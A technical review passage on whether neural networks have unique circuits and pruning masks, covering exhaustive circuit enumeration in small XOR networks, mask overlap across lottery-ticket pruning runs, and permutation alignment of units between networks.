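The hand-built examples show that several smallest networks can exist for a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how often ordinary training produces a network with several working circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained networks small enough for a computer to try every circuit in them.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, trained on XOR. They listed all its circuits and ran each one on the XOR validation data with the rest of the network removed. A circuit passed if it made no mistakes, and 85 passed.

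They then looked for every way to read each of the 85 circuits as a diagram of logic gates. For each unit, they chose a cutoff that splits its values into 0 and 1, and looked for a gate that turns the labels of its inputs into its own label. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of about 45,500.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for units that behave like its intermediate steps. A unit matched only if replacing its value with one from a different input had the right effect on the output, which is a stricter test than comparing outputs. They tried two formulas, and the network contained perfect matches for both, with 159 possible placements in total.

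The 85 circuits are all the circuits without errors, not 85 smallest networks, since a large one may contain a smaller one that also works. The number of readings needs even more caution. Méloux and colleagues analysed a second XOR network of the same size, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings, and they print all 24 readings of one circuit. In some of these, one unit in the first hidden layer computes NAND ("not both") and another computes NOR ("neither"), and both feed a unit in the second. One reading labels that unit OR, while another labels it a copy of the NAND unit. Both labels always give the same output, because NAND is 1 whenever NOR is 1. Other readings move the unit's cutoff from 0.777 to 0.987, so that it computes XOR itself and the network finishes the task one layer before the output. The total counts both equivalent labels and real differences like this one, so it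 overstates the number of different explanations. It also misses some readings, because the search never spread one gate over several units.

Larger networks had many more readings. Méloux and colleagues varied the width of the two hidden layers from two units to five, and the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Those medians leave out networks with no valid reading. No network had exactly one reading. The median number of matches between formulas and units rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one match. The number of readings grows exponentially with the size of a circuit, so the rise to 910,000 is weak evidence of how fast the number of circuits grows. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports significantly more equivalent circuits with larger hidden layers, also in small networks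 trained on logic tasks.

More training does not get rid of the extra circuits. The networks had stopped training once the error was low but not zero, so Méloux and colleagues tested whether incomplete learning was the cause. They lowered the stopping point from an error of 0.1 to 0.000001. They found fewer circuits at 0.1, but below that the number did not change significantly. They also found several explanations in networks with random, untrained weights that happened to compute a logic gate.

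Adding random noise to the inputs during training had a larger effect, and it went in both directions.

| Average per network | Without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Readings per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Total readings | 107,000 | 285,000 |

Training with noise, which makes a network give the right answer near the four inputs as well as on them, nearly halved the number of perfect circuits. More than 28 still remained on average, and each had more interpretations than without noise. Showing the network some of the four inputs much more often than others produced more circuits and fewer interpretations per circuit.

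Uniqueness also depends on the task. When one network had to compute several gates at once, the number of readings for each gate fell, at least up to four gates, probably because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports that simpler tasks leave more redundant circuits, and that task complexity strongly predicts non-uniqueness. It found only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that push weights toward zero. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

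All of these tasks have very few distinct inputs, which makes it easy for a circuit to pass. So Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 units, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list every circuit in the whole network, but they could list those in the last few layers, using the values that the earlier layers produced for the training images. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those last layers alone. Each one, combined with the complete earlier layers, gives a circuit for the entire network.

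## Do repeated training and pruning runs keep the same connections?

The small XOR networks each contained dozens of error-free circuits. A larger network presumably contains many more, but repeated runs could still arrive at the same one if training and pruning favoured it. Testing this requires running the whole procedure several times and comparing the masks. Researchers did the experiments below between 2020 and 2022, on image classifiers that are small by today's standards.

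### Five starting points, five runs each

Grosse and Backes ran the most direct test in 2020, with five pruning runs from each of five sets of starting weights. Comparing the masks from every pair of runs that shared starting weights gave 50 comparisons per network. Their small network has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by three fully connected layers. They trained it on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and also pruned ResNet18, a larger network, on CIFAR-10.

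The table gives the overlap between two masks of the small network as a percentage of mask size. In the "partly fixed" columns, some of the other random choices were also the same in every run.

| Layer | Fashion-MNIST, only start fixed | Fashion-MNIST, partly fixed | CIFAR-10, only start fixed | CIFAR-10, partly fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected by chance | about 10 | about 10 | about 5 | about 5 |
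| 1 | under 20, some at 26 | some above 70 | under 20 | some above 50 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 | 30 to 60 | 0 to 12 | 5 to 45 |
| 3 | about 10 | about 30 | about 5 | 10 to 20 |
| 4 | about 10 | 30 to 40 | about 5 | 15 to 25 |
| 5 | 3 to 20 | 25 to 45 | 0 to 15, one at 19 | 5 to 32.5 |

When only the starting weights were fixed, the overlaps scattered around the chance value. The 26 per cent overlap in the first layer could also be due to chance, because that layer has only 150 weights on Fashion-MNIST. If each mask keeps 15 of them, two masks that share four overlap by 27 per cent, and about one random pair in 20 shares at least four. ResNet18 gave similar results, with most overlaps in its inner layers between 0 and 5 per cent and a chance value of about 2.5 per cent.

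The pruning levels for these results are uncertain, because the captions give densities of 20 and 10 per cent, twice the plotted chance values. A miscounted pruning step would explain this. The small network's schedule goes through densities of 50, 40, 20, 10, 5 and 2 per cent, so moving each caption on by one step gives chance values of 10 and 5 per cent, as plotted. The ResNet18 caption fits too, since its next step has a density of 2 per cent. At a density of 50 per cent, the plotted chance value is 50 per cent, which is correct if overlap is measured as a share of mask size (the Jaccard value would be 33 per cent). If this explanation is right, the comparison between observed and expected overlap still holds, but it would be wrong to quote "10 per cent overlap at 80 per cent sparsity", because 10 per cent is below chance at that sparsity.

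The masks also come from late in the pruning schedule. The small networks' accuracy peaked after the first or second pruning step, so some of these masks aren't strictly winning tickets. But the overlaps at 50 per cent density are also near chance, so the result doesn't depend on the late steps.

Grosse and Backes then looked for agreement across all five runs from the same start. At a density of one half, a weight in one random mask has a 1/2⁴, or 6 per cent, chance of also being in the other four. On Fashion-MNIST, the observed figure was around 7 per cent in most layers and 10 per cent in the first. On CIFAR-10, it was around 8 per cent. About 2 to 3 per cent of weights were in none of the five masks, compared with 3 per cent expected by chance. The first layer might have a small shared core, but nothing in these results looks like a recurring mechanism.

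Fixing more of the randomness raised the overlaps to several times the chance value, and in most layers nearly all of them fell outside the range expected by chance. Some of this excess remained even when the networks learned different tasks. When one network learned Fashion-MNIST and another learned handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, their fourth-layer masks shared 7.5 to 15 per cent of their weights, compared with 5 per cent by chance. The random numbers that the runs share are probably part of the reason the same connections survive on different tasks.

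### What the output test rules out

Grosse and Backes tested whether the masks differed only because the same units had ended up in different places. They compared the pruned networks' outputs, because the distance between outputs would be zero if one network were a reordered copy of another. The distance was never zero, and they concluded that the networks were not instances of one network.

That conclusion holds only for exact copies. If two runs produce the same wiring in a different order, but with weights that differ in the third decimal place, their outputs will differ slightly and they will fail the test. Exact copies are unlikely anyway, because training with a different data order gives different final weights even when the mask and starting weights are identical. Detecting near-copies requires alignment, which the next section covers.

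Oddly, outputs in the test were slightly more similar between networks with different starting weights than between networks with the same ones. If sharing starting weights had any effect, one would expect it to make the outputs more similar.

### Changing the pruning method

Repeated runs test whether one method keeps the same connections each time. Paganini and Forde (2020), in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, tested whether different methods keep the same connections when the seed is the same. They trained LeNet on handwritten digits with five seeds and removed 20 per cent of what remained in each layer per round. Some methods removed the smallest individual connections, while others removed whole channels (the feature maps that one convolutional layer passes to the next), ranked by some measure of the size of their weights.

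The channel-removal methods reached similar accuracy, but their masks had little or no overlap by the later rounds. The two most similar methods ranked channels by the sum of absolute weights and by the sum of squares, as expected, since these rankings are nearly equivalent. Masks from removing channels and from removing single connections differ partly because equal removal rates leave different numbers of weights, which lowers the Jaccard score. This size difference can't explain the near-zero overlap between methods that all remove channels at the same rate.

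Paganini and Forde compared resetting the surviving weights with continuing to train them from their current values, using the same pruning rule. Accuracy was comparable, but the two methods' masks differed more with every round.

The pruned networks also made different mistakes on test images, so they differ in the functions they compute as well as in the connections they keep. It is harder to tell how much of this difference comes from the masks, because two copies of a ResNet-20 subnetwork with the same mask and starting weights still gave different predictions on about 1,100 of 10,000 images.

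Paganini and Forde got the same result across 28 combinations of four architectures and seven datasets. They also pruned copies of LeNet with identical starting weights on different tasks. At a density of about 1 per cent, the masks shared 6 to 10 per cent of their kept weights. This is well above the 1 per cent expected for the network as a whole, but they used global pruning, which raises the overlap expected by chance. The shared "backbone" they describe may therefore partly reflect shared layer densities.

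They also found that tickets from one dataset could usually be retrained on another with competitive accuracy, although each did best on its original dataset. This raises a different problem for interpreting a mask as the mechanism for a task.

### Thirty data orders

Hayou, He and Dziugaite (2021), in *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning*, varied only the data order. They used a fully connected network with layers of 1,000 units, trained on handwritten digits, and ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained each network 30 times from the same starting weights, applied magnitude pruning each time, and recorded how often each weight survived. Many weights survived in some runs and not in others. They suggest that there may therefore be no single best sparse architecture.

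Their plots leave out the weights that all 30 runs kept and those that all 30 removed, and the paper doesn't give the size of either group. At a density of 10 per cent, 30 random masks would all remove the same 4 per cent of weights (0.9³⁰), so a modest group of always-removed weights would be unremarkable. But the chance that a given weight survives in 30 random masks is one in 10³⁰, so even a few always-kept weights would be strong evidence of a recurring core. Without these counts, the experiment shows that data order changes the mask, but not how much of the mask changes.

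Hayou and colleagues expect the trained weights to depend partly on the starting weights. They argue that a weight that starts out very small compared with the others will probably still be small after training, especially in a network with many spare weights and a low learning rate.

### Fifty fresh starts

*Signing the Supermask* (Koster, Grothe and Rettinger, 2022) reports the largest number of repeats. A supermask is a mask for an untrained network. The weights keep their random starting values, and only the mask is trained. In the signed version, the mask can keep a weight, remove it or multiply it by −1. Within a layer, all weights start with the same magnitude and a random sign, so nearly everything the network learns is in the mask. On handwritten digits, a fully connected network reached 97.5 per cent accuracy with 3.8 per cent of its weights, about the same as with ordinary training.

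Koster and colleagues ran each of the smaller networks 50 times with new weights and new starting mask values, and reported "strikingly similar subnetworks". In the first layer of the digit network, the average mask removed 97.2 per cent of the weights, and 54 per cent were removed in all 50 runs. That is more than twice the 24 per cent (0.972⁵⁰) expected if the masks were random.

When every run starts from new weights, any agreement beyond chance in which first-layer connections are kept must come from the pixels. Each first-layer weight connects a pixel to a hidden unit. Pixel 1 is the top left corner of the image in every run, but hidden unit 1 has no fixed meaning across runs.

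The data fit this. Of the 784 pixels, 284 lost all their connections in every run, which Koster and colleagues attribute to the image background carrying no information about the digit. Those pixels account for 36 per cent of the weights in the layer. Without them, the share of weights removed in every run falls to 28 per cent, compared with 11 per cent expected by chance. Another 80 pixels kept only a handful of connections across the 50 runs, so differences between the remaining pixels can plausibly explain the rest of the gap. The masks are similar in which pixels they keep connected, but this gives no reason to think they are similar further inside the network.

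The same argument applies to the convolutional networks, where the similarity scores were highest in the largest and sparsest layers. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that very sparse layers are partly alike by chance. At a density of 1 per cent, 50 random masks would all remove the same 60 per cent of positions (0.99⁵⁰). Pairs of masks also showed similar bands and grids in the first fully connected layer. The inputs to that layer normally arrive in a fixed order, each tied to a place in the image, so these patterns may have the same origin as the empty pixels. Koster and colleagues hope that such similarities will help identify particular important neurons, but hidden units can't be identified by position when each run starts from different weights.

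### Why the results seem to conflict

Grosse and Backes found overlap at chance level between networks with identical starting weights, while Koster and colleagues found more overlap than chance between networks with different ones. The type of layer explains most of this conflict. The excess overlap in the digit network comes from a fully connected layer that reads raw pixels and can drop its weights for the corners of the image. A convolutional layer applies the same filter across the whole image, so it has no separate weights for the corners to drop.

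The disagreement with Hayou and colleagues is harder to resolve, because they held the starting weights fixed, as Grosse and Backes did. The amount of training might explain it. Suppose a weight's final value is its starting value plus a change that differs between runs, and that the starting values and the changes both follow bell curves. If the changes have the same spread as the starting values, two masks that each keep the largest tenth of the weights will share about 24 per cent of them. If the changes have twice that spread, the overlap falls to about 12 per cent, barely more than the 10 per cent expected by chance. So runs should give similar masks in a wide network whose weights move little, but not in a small one whose weights move a lot.

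This model probably understates the overlap, because when two runs learn the same task from the same starting weights, their weights should change partly in the same direction. The overlap would be at chance level only if the starting weights had almost no influence on the result.

Grosse and Backes measured that influence by correlating the starting values of the surviving weights with their final values. With only the starting weights fixed, the correlations on Fashion-MNIST centred on zero. With more of the randomness fixed, they were all above 0.65, and on CIFAR-10 most were above 0.9. This is strange, because fixing a random choice only makes the second run repeat what the first one did. It shouldn't change how far weights move within a run. Accuracy also rose when they fixed more of the randomness, which is puzzling for the same reason.

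Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. One possibility is that the runs described as sharing their starting weights actually started from new ones. This would explain the zero correlations, the chance overlaps between hidden layers, and why a shared start gave no extra similarity in the output test. It is a guess from the published numbers, and checking it would require the code. If it is correct, the experiment only compared different starting points. The finding that masks differ "even if the initial weights are fixed" therefore needs an independent repeat before anyone relies on it. The partly fixed runs show that a shared start can clearly affect the masks and still give masks that differ in most of their weights.

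### How data order can change so much

Whatever went on in those runs, there is good evidence that data order alone can send a network somewhere else. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for *k* steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with a different data order and different image augmentation. They then mixed the two sets of final weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, in varying proportions and measured the error of each mixture. The result is the error barrier:

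$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_1) + E(W_2)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the error rate. If the barrier is close to zero (they allow 2 percentage points), the copies lie in the same low-error region, and the network counts as stable. If the barrier is high, the copies lie in different regions.

When they made the copies at the start of training, only LeNet on handwritten digits was stable. For every larger network, the error rose to the level of random guessing somewhere along the line between the copies. But all the networks became stable early in training.

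| Network | Share of training after which data order no longer separates the copies |
| --- | --- |
| LeNet | 0 per cent |
| VGG-16 | 1.5 per cent |
| ResNet-20 | 3 per cent |
| Inception-v3 | 16 per cent |
| ResNet-50 | 20 per cent |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every copy a full-length training run. The results were indistinguishable from those of the first test, so the outcome depends on the state of the network when the copies separate rather than the training time left.

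For pruning, this means that the first few per cent of training can determine which weights end up large. Magnitude pruning ranks weights only by their final size, so two runs that diverge early may produce quite different rankings. One test would be to make two copies of the network after it has become stable, prune both, and compare the masks, which should overlap much more than masks from copies made at the start. Grosse and Backes make the related suggestion that resetting weights to values from slightly later in training might help because it reduces randomness.

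However, a high barrier doesn't prove that the copies work differently. Swapping the two hidden units of the XOR network $\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2-x_1)$ gives a second network that also computes XOR perfectly, by the same mechanism. Halfway between the two networks, every incoming weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input and gets half the cases wrong. The barrier is high even though the two networks differ only in the order of their units.

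### What does recur

Some properties of pruned networks are much more repeatable than the individual connections.

Repeated runs kept a similar number of weights in experiments by Koster and colleagues, who set no target density and let training determine how many survived. For the digit network, 90 per cent of the runs kept between 3.7 and 3.8 per cent of the weights. For a network with two convolutional layers, the range was 0.58 to 0.62 per cent. The least consistent network kept between 1.9 and 2.6 per cent.

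The size depends on the settings as well as the task. The average for the digit network varied from 3.8 to 5.5 per cent with the method of choosing the starting weights. With a lower learning rate and a weaker penalty on large weights, four convolutional networks of 2.3 to 5.3 million weights all ended up with about 14,000. Koster and colleagues take this as the minimum that the dataset requires. But their even smaller networks still worked, though less accurately, so the minimum depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose.

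The density of each layer also recurs across runs. In Koster and colleagues' convolutional networks, the first layer always lost the smallest share of its weights and the largest layers lost more than 99 per cent, with every method they tried for choosing the starting weights. This recurrence is informative only when the pruning method doesn't fix the layer densities in advance. In Paganini and Forde's LeNet experiments, every layer had the same removal rate by design, so the layer densities had to match across runs.

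A third recurring property is the removal of whole input channels. Paganini and Forde found that when they removed single connections and reset the remaining ones, the second convolutional layer of LeNet lost entire rows of filters that read from the same channel, even though they applied the pruning rule to each weight separately. They argue that weights reading from a channel that contributes little to the output receive only small updates, so these weights stay small and fall below the cutoff together. The pattern disappeared when they continued training without resetting. The type of structure recurs, but which channel is unimportant can vary between starting points because channel numbering is as arbitrary as the numbering of hidden units.

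If layer densities and channels matter more than individual connections, random masks with sensible layer densities should train fairly well. Paganini and Forde give a clean example, because their methods fix the share removed from each layer. Removing channels by magnitude worked only slightly better than removing them at random. Removing individual connections at random worked worse than removing channels at random, so the arrangement of the surviving connections has some effect even when they are chosen at random.

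Frankle and colleagues compared masks from iterative magnitude pruning with random masks of the same overall density, starting both from the original weights. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Network and training | Density | Full network | Magnitude mask | Random mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 3.5 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20, standard | 16.8 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
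| ResNet-20, low learning rate | 8.6 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| VGG-16, standard | 1.5 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 |
| VGG-16, gradual warm-up | 1.5 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.1 |

A VGG-16 with 1.5 per cent of its weights, chosen at random, still classifies about 90 per cent of images correctly. On the standard ResNet-20, the magnitude mask has no advantage over a random one. The pruned ResNet-20 is also unstable, and Frankle and colleagues found that the sparsest magnitude-pruned networks matched the full network only when they were stable.

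Where the magnitude masks do match the full network, the choice of connections matters. On LeNet, the random mask makes almost twice as many errors (3.3 per cent against 1.8). On ResNet-20 with a low learning rate, it loses more than three points. Iterative magnitude pruning therefore finds masks that are better than most, but a huge number of others could be just as good. A layer of 10,080 weights has about 10¹⁴²¹ different masks that keep a tenth of them. If only one in a trillion were as good as the one that pruning found, there would still be about 10¹⁴⁰⁹ of them, and two of these need not share more connections than expected by chance.

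## Do the differences disappear when units are reordered?

The order of hidden units within a layer is arbitrary, so two masks with low overlap may have the same wiring with the units in a different order. For example, if a mask keeps a tenth of the connections between two hidden layers of 100 units each, randomly reordering the units in both layers produces a mask that shares only about a tenth of its connections with the original. An unrelated mask of the same density would share about as many.

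The objection matters most for the chance-level overlaps that Grosse and Backes found. If those runs started from different weights, they could have produced nearly the same network with its units in a different order, and the overlap would still have been at chance level.

### Matching the units of two networks

The remedy is to align the networks before comparing them. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, align a trained network A with a trained network B as follows, one layer at a time from the input:

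1. Feed the same $n$ training images to both networks and record the activity of every hidden unit. For a layer $l$ with $d$ units, this gives two tables with $d$ rows and $n$ columns, $Z^A_l$ and $Z^B_l$.
2. Give every pair of units, one from each network, a score for how well their activities agree across the images.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This pairing is a permutation, $\pi_l$.
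4. Put A's units into the order of their partners in B, and move their weights and mask entries with them.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$\pi_l = \arg\min_{\pi} \lVert Z^B_l - \pi Z^A_l \rVert = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \langle \pi,\ Z^B_l (Z^A_l)^\top \rangle .$$

Matching the units of B to those of A is an assignment problem, like giving each of *d* workers one of *d* jobs. Taking the best pair first can miss the highest total correlation. Suppose unit 1 of B correlates 0.9 with unit 1 of A and 0.8 with unit 2 of A, while unit 2 of B correlates 0.8 with unit 1 of A and 0.1 with unit 2 of A. Pairing the two first units leaves a pair with a correlation of 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The crossed pairing gives 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the pairing with the highest total without trying every order.

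Step 4 changes the weights $W_l$, biases $b_l$ and mask $m_l$ of each layer to

$$W'_l = \pi_l W_l \pi_{l-1}^\top, \qquad b'_l = \pi_l b_l, \qquad m'_l = \pi_l m_l \pi_{l-1}^\top .$$

Multiplying by $\pi_l$ on the left reorders the rows, one per unit in this layer. Multiplying by $\pi_{l-1}^\top$ on the right reorders the columns, one per unit in the previous layer. The network's inputs and outputs keep their order. In the six-weight network, reordering the hidden units turns mask A into mask B, so the Jaccard similarity between the two masks rises from 0 to 1.

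Another method, weight matching, pairs units by their weights instead of their activities. Each weight matrix then depends on two permutations, and finding the best combination for the whole network is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large networks. The usual algorithm improves one layer at a time, in random order, until nothing improves, and it can get stuck at an order that is good but not the best. With activities, the best pairing for each layer can be found exactly, but it can still be poor, because a one-to-one pairing can't represent two units in A that together do what a single unit does in B.

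### How good is the match?

Researchers check an alignment by mixing the two networks' weights and measuring the error barrier. For the two XOR networks that differed only in the order of their units, swapping the units back removes this barrier.

Reordering units removes most of the error barrier between real networks, but not all of it. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. Reordering the units to align each pair reduced the barrier from around 70 percentage points to between 3 and 8. Sharma and colleagues call such networks "essentially linearly connected", although Frankle and colleagues allowed a barrier of only 2 points.

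Adnan and colleagues make the test easier to pass by first correcting the mixed network with a method called REPAIR. Averaging two units that don't correlate perfectly gives a unit that varies less than either (with a correlation of 0.5, its variance is three quarters of theirs), and this shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. REPAIR rescales the units to undo it. The barrier then falls as networks get wider, but it remains noticeably higher for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

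A low barrier doesn't mean that each unit has one true counterpart. Sharma and colleagues trained three networks and aligned two of them, A and B, with the third. If counterparts were unique, aligning A and B through the third network would pair their units in the same way as aligning them directly. The two pairings were dissimilar, and widening the networks didn't make them more similar. The barrier between A and B was also much higher after indirect alignment, though it fell with width. Either the matching methods make many mistakes, or there are many acceptable pairings.

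Alignment can also fail altogether. When Sharma and colleagues trained VGG-16 with a very low learning rate, neither matching method found a good order. They don't count this as evidence that no such order exists, since another method might find one.

### Training one network with another's mask

Adnan and colleagues used alignment to explain why winning tickets work badly with new starting weights. They hypothesize that the mask fits the units of the network it came from, and that it would work in another network if it were matched to the right units.

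They trained two dense networks, A and B, from different starting weights for 200 epochs. They pruned A in rounds, each time removing the smallest fifth of its remaining weights, ranked across all layers, and training for another 50 epochs without resetting the weights. They reordered A's mask to fit B, reset B to its weights from an early epoch *k*, and trained it with the reordered mask. They compared this with the original ticket (A's mask on A's own weights from epoch *k*) and with A's mask applied to B without reordering.

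The table gives test accuracies in per cent for ResNet-20 with *k* = 50, averaged over three runs. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Width is relative to the standard network.

| Width | Density | CIFAR-10, original ticket | CIFAR-10, reordered | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-100, original ticket | CIFAR-100, reordered | CIFAR-100, unaltered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
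| 1 | 0.20 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 67.8 | 64.5 | 63.4 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 65.1 | 61.5 | 59.2 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 85.3 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 49.2 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 95.1 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 74.2 | 71.9 | 68.7 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.0 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 95.7 | 82.0 | 81.1 | 79.6 |
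| 16 | 0.03 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.1 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 76.9 |

The reordered mask beats the unaltered one in every row, and the advantage is generally larger at lower densities. At a density of 0.03 and standard width, reordering closes 30 per cent of the gap between the unaltered mask and the original ticket on CIFAR-10, and 45 per cent on CIFAR-100. At 16 times the width, it closes 78 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64 per cent on CIFAR-100.

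Adnan and colleagues attribute the effect of width to better alignment, and the falling barriers support this. But a wider network also keeps more weights at the same density, so the choice of mask matters less, and part of the convergence in the table would have happened without alignment. At a density of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the unaltered mask is 3.7 points below the original ticket at standard width but only 1.0 point below it at 16 times that width.

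Results for other networks vary. On VGG-11, a smaller version of VGG-16, the reordered mask does about as well as the original ticket at a density of 0.10 (91.0 against 91.1 per cent, with 89.8 for the unaltered mask). On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, reordering closes only about a quarter of the gap between the unaltered mask and the original ticket. With *k* = 25 and a density of 0.10, the original ticket gets 70.7 per cent, the reordered mask 66.4 and the unaltered mask 64.8. Adnan and colleagues suspect that the units were poorly matched, partly because they recorded activities on only a small part of the training data.

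The unaltered mask is a useful baseline. It is close to a random mask with A's layer densities, because A's hidden units have no particular relation to B's. The widest ResNet-20 still gets 95.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 3 per cent of its weights, chosen for a different network. Correct placement of the connections can therefore account for only about one percentage point of accuracy.

### Why B needs some training first

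Reordering helps very little if B goes back to its untrained weights. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100 for the widest ResNet-20 at a density of 0.03:

| Reset to epoch | Original ticket | Reordered mask | Unaltered mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| 10 | 81.1 | 79.1 | 76.7 |
| 50 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 76.9 |
| 100 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 75.5 |

With a reset to epoch 0, reordering gained at most 1.1 points in the ResNet-20 experiments. The gain was larger once B had had some training. With later resets, the unaltered mask eventually performed worse, probably because B's units had by then taken on their own roles and A's mask cut connections they relied on.

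Experiments by Sharma and colleagues suggest that these roles form early in training. They trained two networks, found the reordering of units that aligned them at the end, and then trained new copies of both from earlier checkpoints, with the data in a different order. The same reordering also aligned copies that started from about the fifth epoch or later. So if a copy splits off after that point, its units mostly keep the parent's roles.

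Finding the right order early in training is harder. Adnan and colleagues matched the fully trained A to B after B had trained for only 5 epochs. For the standard ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at a density of 0.05, this gave an accuracy of 87.4 per cent, compared with 88.3 when they matched A to the fully trained B and 87.3 with no reordering. At other densities, early matching kept more of the advantage of reordering, but the differences are about as large as the spread between runs.

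In *Deconstructing the Structure of Sparse Neural Networks*, Van Gelder, Wortsman and Ehsani (2020) tested whether the wiring has any value apart from the weights. They took masks for ResNet-18, gave the networks fresh random weights and retrained them on CIFAR-10. Masks from iterative magnitude pruning did about as well as random masks. The naming objection doesn't apply here, because units differ only by chance before training, so attaching the mask to them in another order would make no difference on average. Whatever makes these masks good must come from how they fit a particular network's early weights.

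Some sparse wirings, however, keep part of their value when given new weights, even without alignment. Van Gelder and colleagues also tested masks from Discovering Neural Wirings and RigL, two methods that keep changing the connections during training. With fresh weights, those masks did better than random ones, especially at high sparsity.

### The same mask, but different functions

If a reordered mask recreated A's mechanism inside B, we might expect the resulting networks to give similar answers. Adnan and colleagues measured how similar the answers were for the standard ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at a density of 0.10, with five networks of each kind. An ensemble combines the predictions of all five.

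| The five networks have | Accuracy | Images on which predictions differ | Ensemble accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| separately found masks and different starting weights | 91.1 | 9.3 | 93.3 |
| the same mask and starting weights (original ticket) | 91.2 | 3.5 | 91.4 |
| the same mask, reordered to fit different starting weights | 89.4 | 10.7 | 91.8 |
| the same mask, unaltered, with different starting weights | 88.7 | 11.3 | 91.1 |

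(All figures are per cent.)

The five networks with reordered copies of one mask disagree slightly more often than the five whose masks come from separate pruning runs. Their lower accuracy allows more disagreement, but both groups' disagreement rates are about half the maximum possible. The full output probabilities are somewhat more similar among the networks with reordered masks than among the separately pruned ones. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-20 four times the standard width.

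Adnan and colleagues present the diversity as an advantage, because networks that make different mistakes form better ensembles. They attribute this diversity to the reordered masks, but the unaltered masks produce just as much, so its main source must be the different starting weights. Even a perfect overlap between masks after alignment wouldn't imply that the networks compute similar functions, because the networks in the third row have identical masks up to the order of their units and still disagree on about one image in ten.

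### Would pruning B have found this mask?

Sharma and colleagues had already reused masks in this way, with stronger results. They pruned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, resetting the weights to their values at epoch 5 of 150 after each round, and reordered the mask to fit an independently trained network. With the reordered mask, the second network matched the full network's accuracy for up to 12 rounds of pruning, a density of about 0.07. It never matched that accuracy with the original mask.

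They also pruned B directly, removing all its smallest weights in a single step. This mask stopped matching the full network at a higher density than the mask borrowed from A did. So a mask found over many rounds on A can work better for B than one found in a single step on B.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the two networks, A and B, have similar "winning ticket" structures. Their accuracy results show that A's mask works in B, but not that pruning B would have produced that mask. Testing this would require pruning A and B separately, reordering one mask with the permutation that aligns the dense networks, and comparing the number of connections the masks share in each layer with the number expected by chance.

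No well-known study seems to have reordered units and then measured the overlap between masks pruned from dense networks, though one may exist. Adnan and colleagues could have done so with the five separately found masks behind the first row of the diversity table, but they do not report how much those masks overlap. Sharma and colleagues also came close. They pruned pairs of networks separately and aligned them using the unit order found for the dense networks, but they measured the barrier between the networks rather than the overlap between their masks.

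A low barrier between two pruned networks doesn't require their masks to agree, because mixing the networks keeps every connection that either mask keeps. But the overlap can be calculated from the mixture's density. If both masks have density *d* and the mixture has density *u*, their Jaccard similarity is (2*d* − *u*)/*u*. For two masks of density 0.10, a mixture density of 0.19 means they overlap only as much as expected by chance, while 0.12 means a similarity of 0.67. Sharma and colleagues plot barriers against the density of the mixed network in an appendix, but they don't calculate the overlap from it.

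Two other findings in the same paper hint that, after reordering, the masks overlap more than expected by chance but far from completely. When Sharma and colleagues matched two dense networks by their weights, removing the smallest weights first left the match just as good, while removing random weights made it worse. The large weights, which magnitude pruning keeps, must therefore correspond to some extent between networks, so chance-level overlap is unlikely after alignment. However, matching two separately pruned networks directly gave a higher barrier than using the order from the dense networks. Direct matching should be easy if the masks are nearly identical after reordering.

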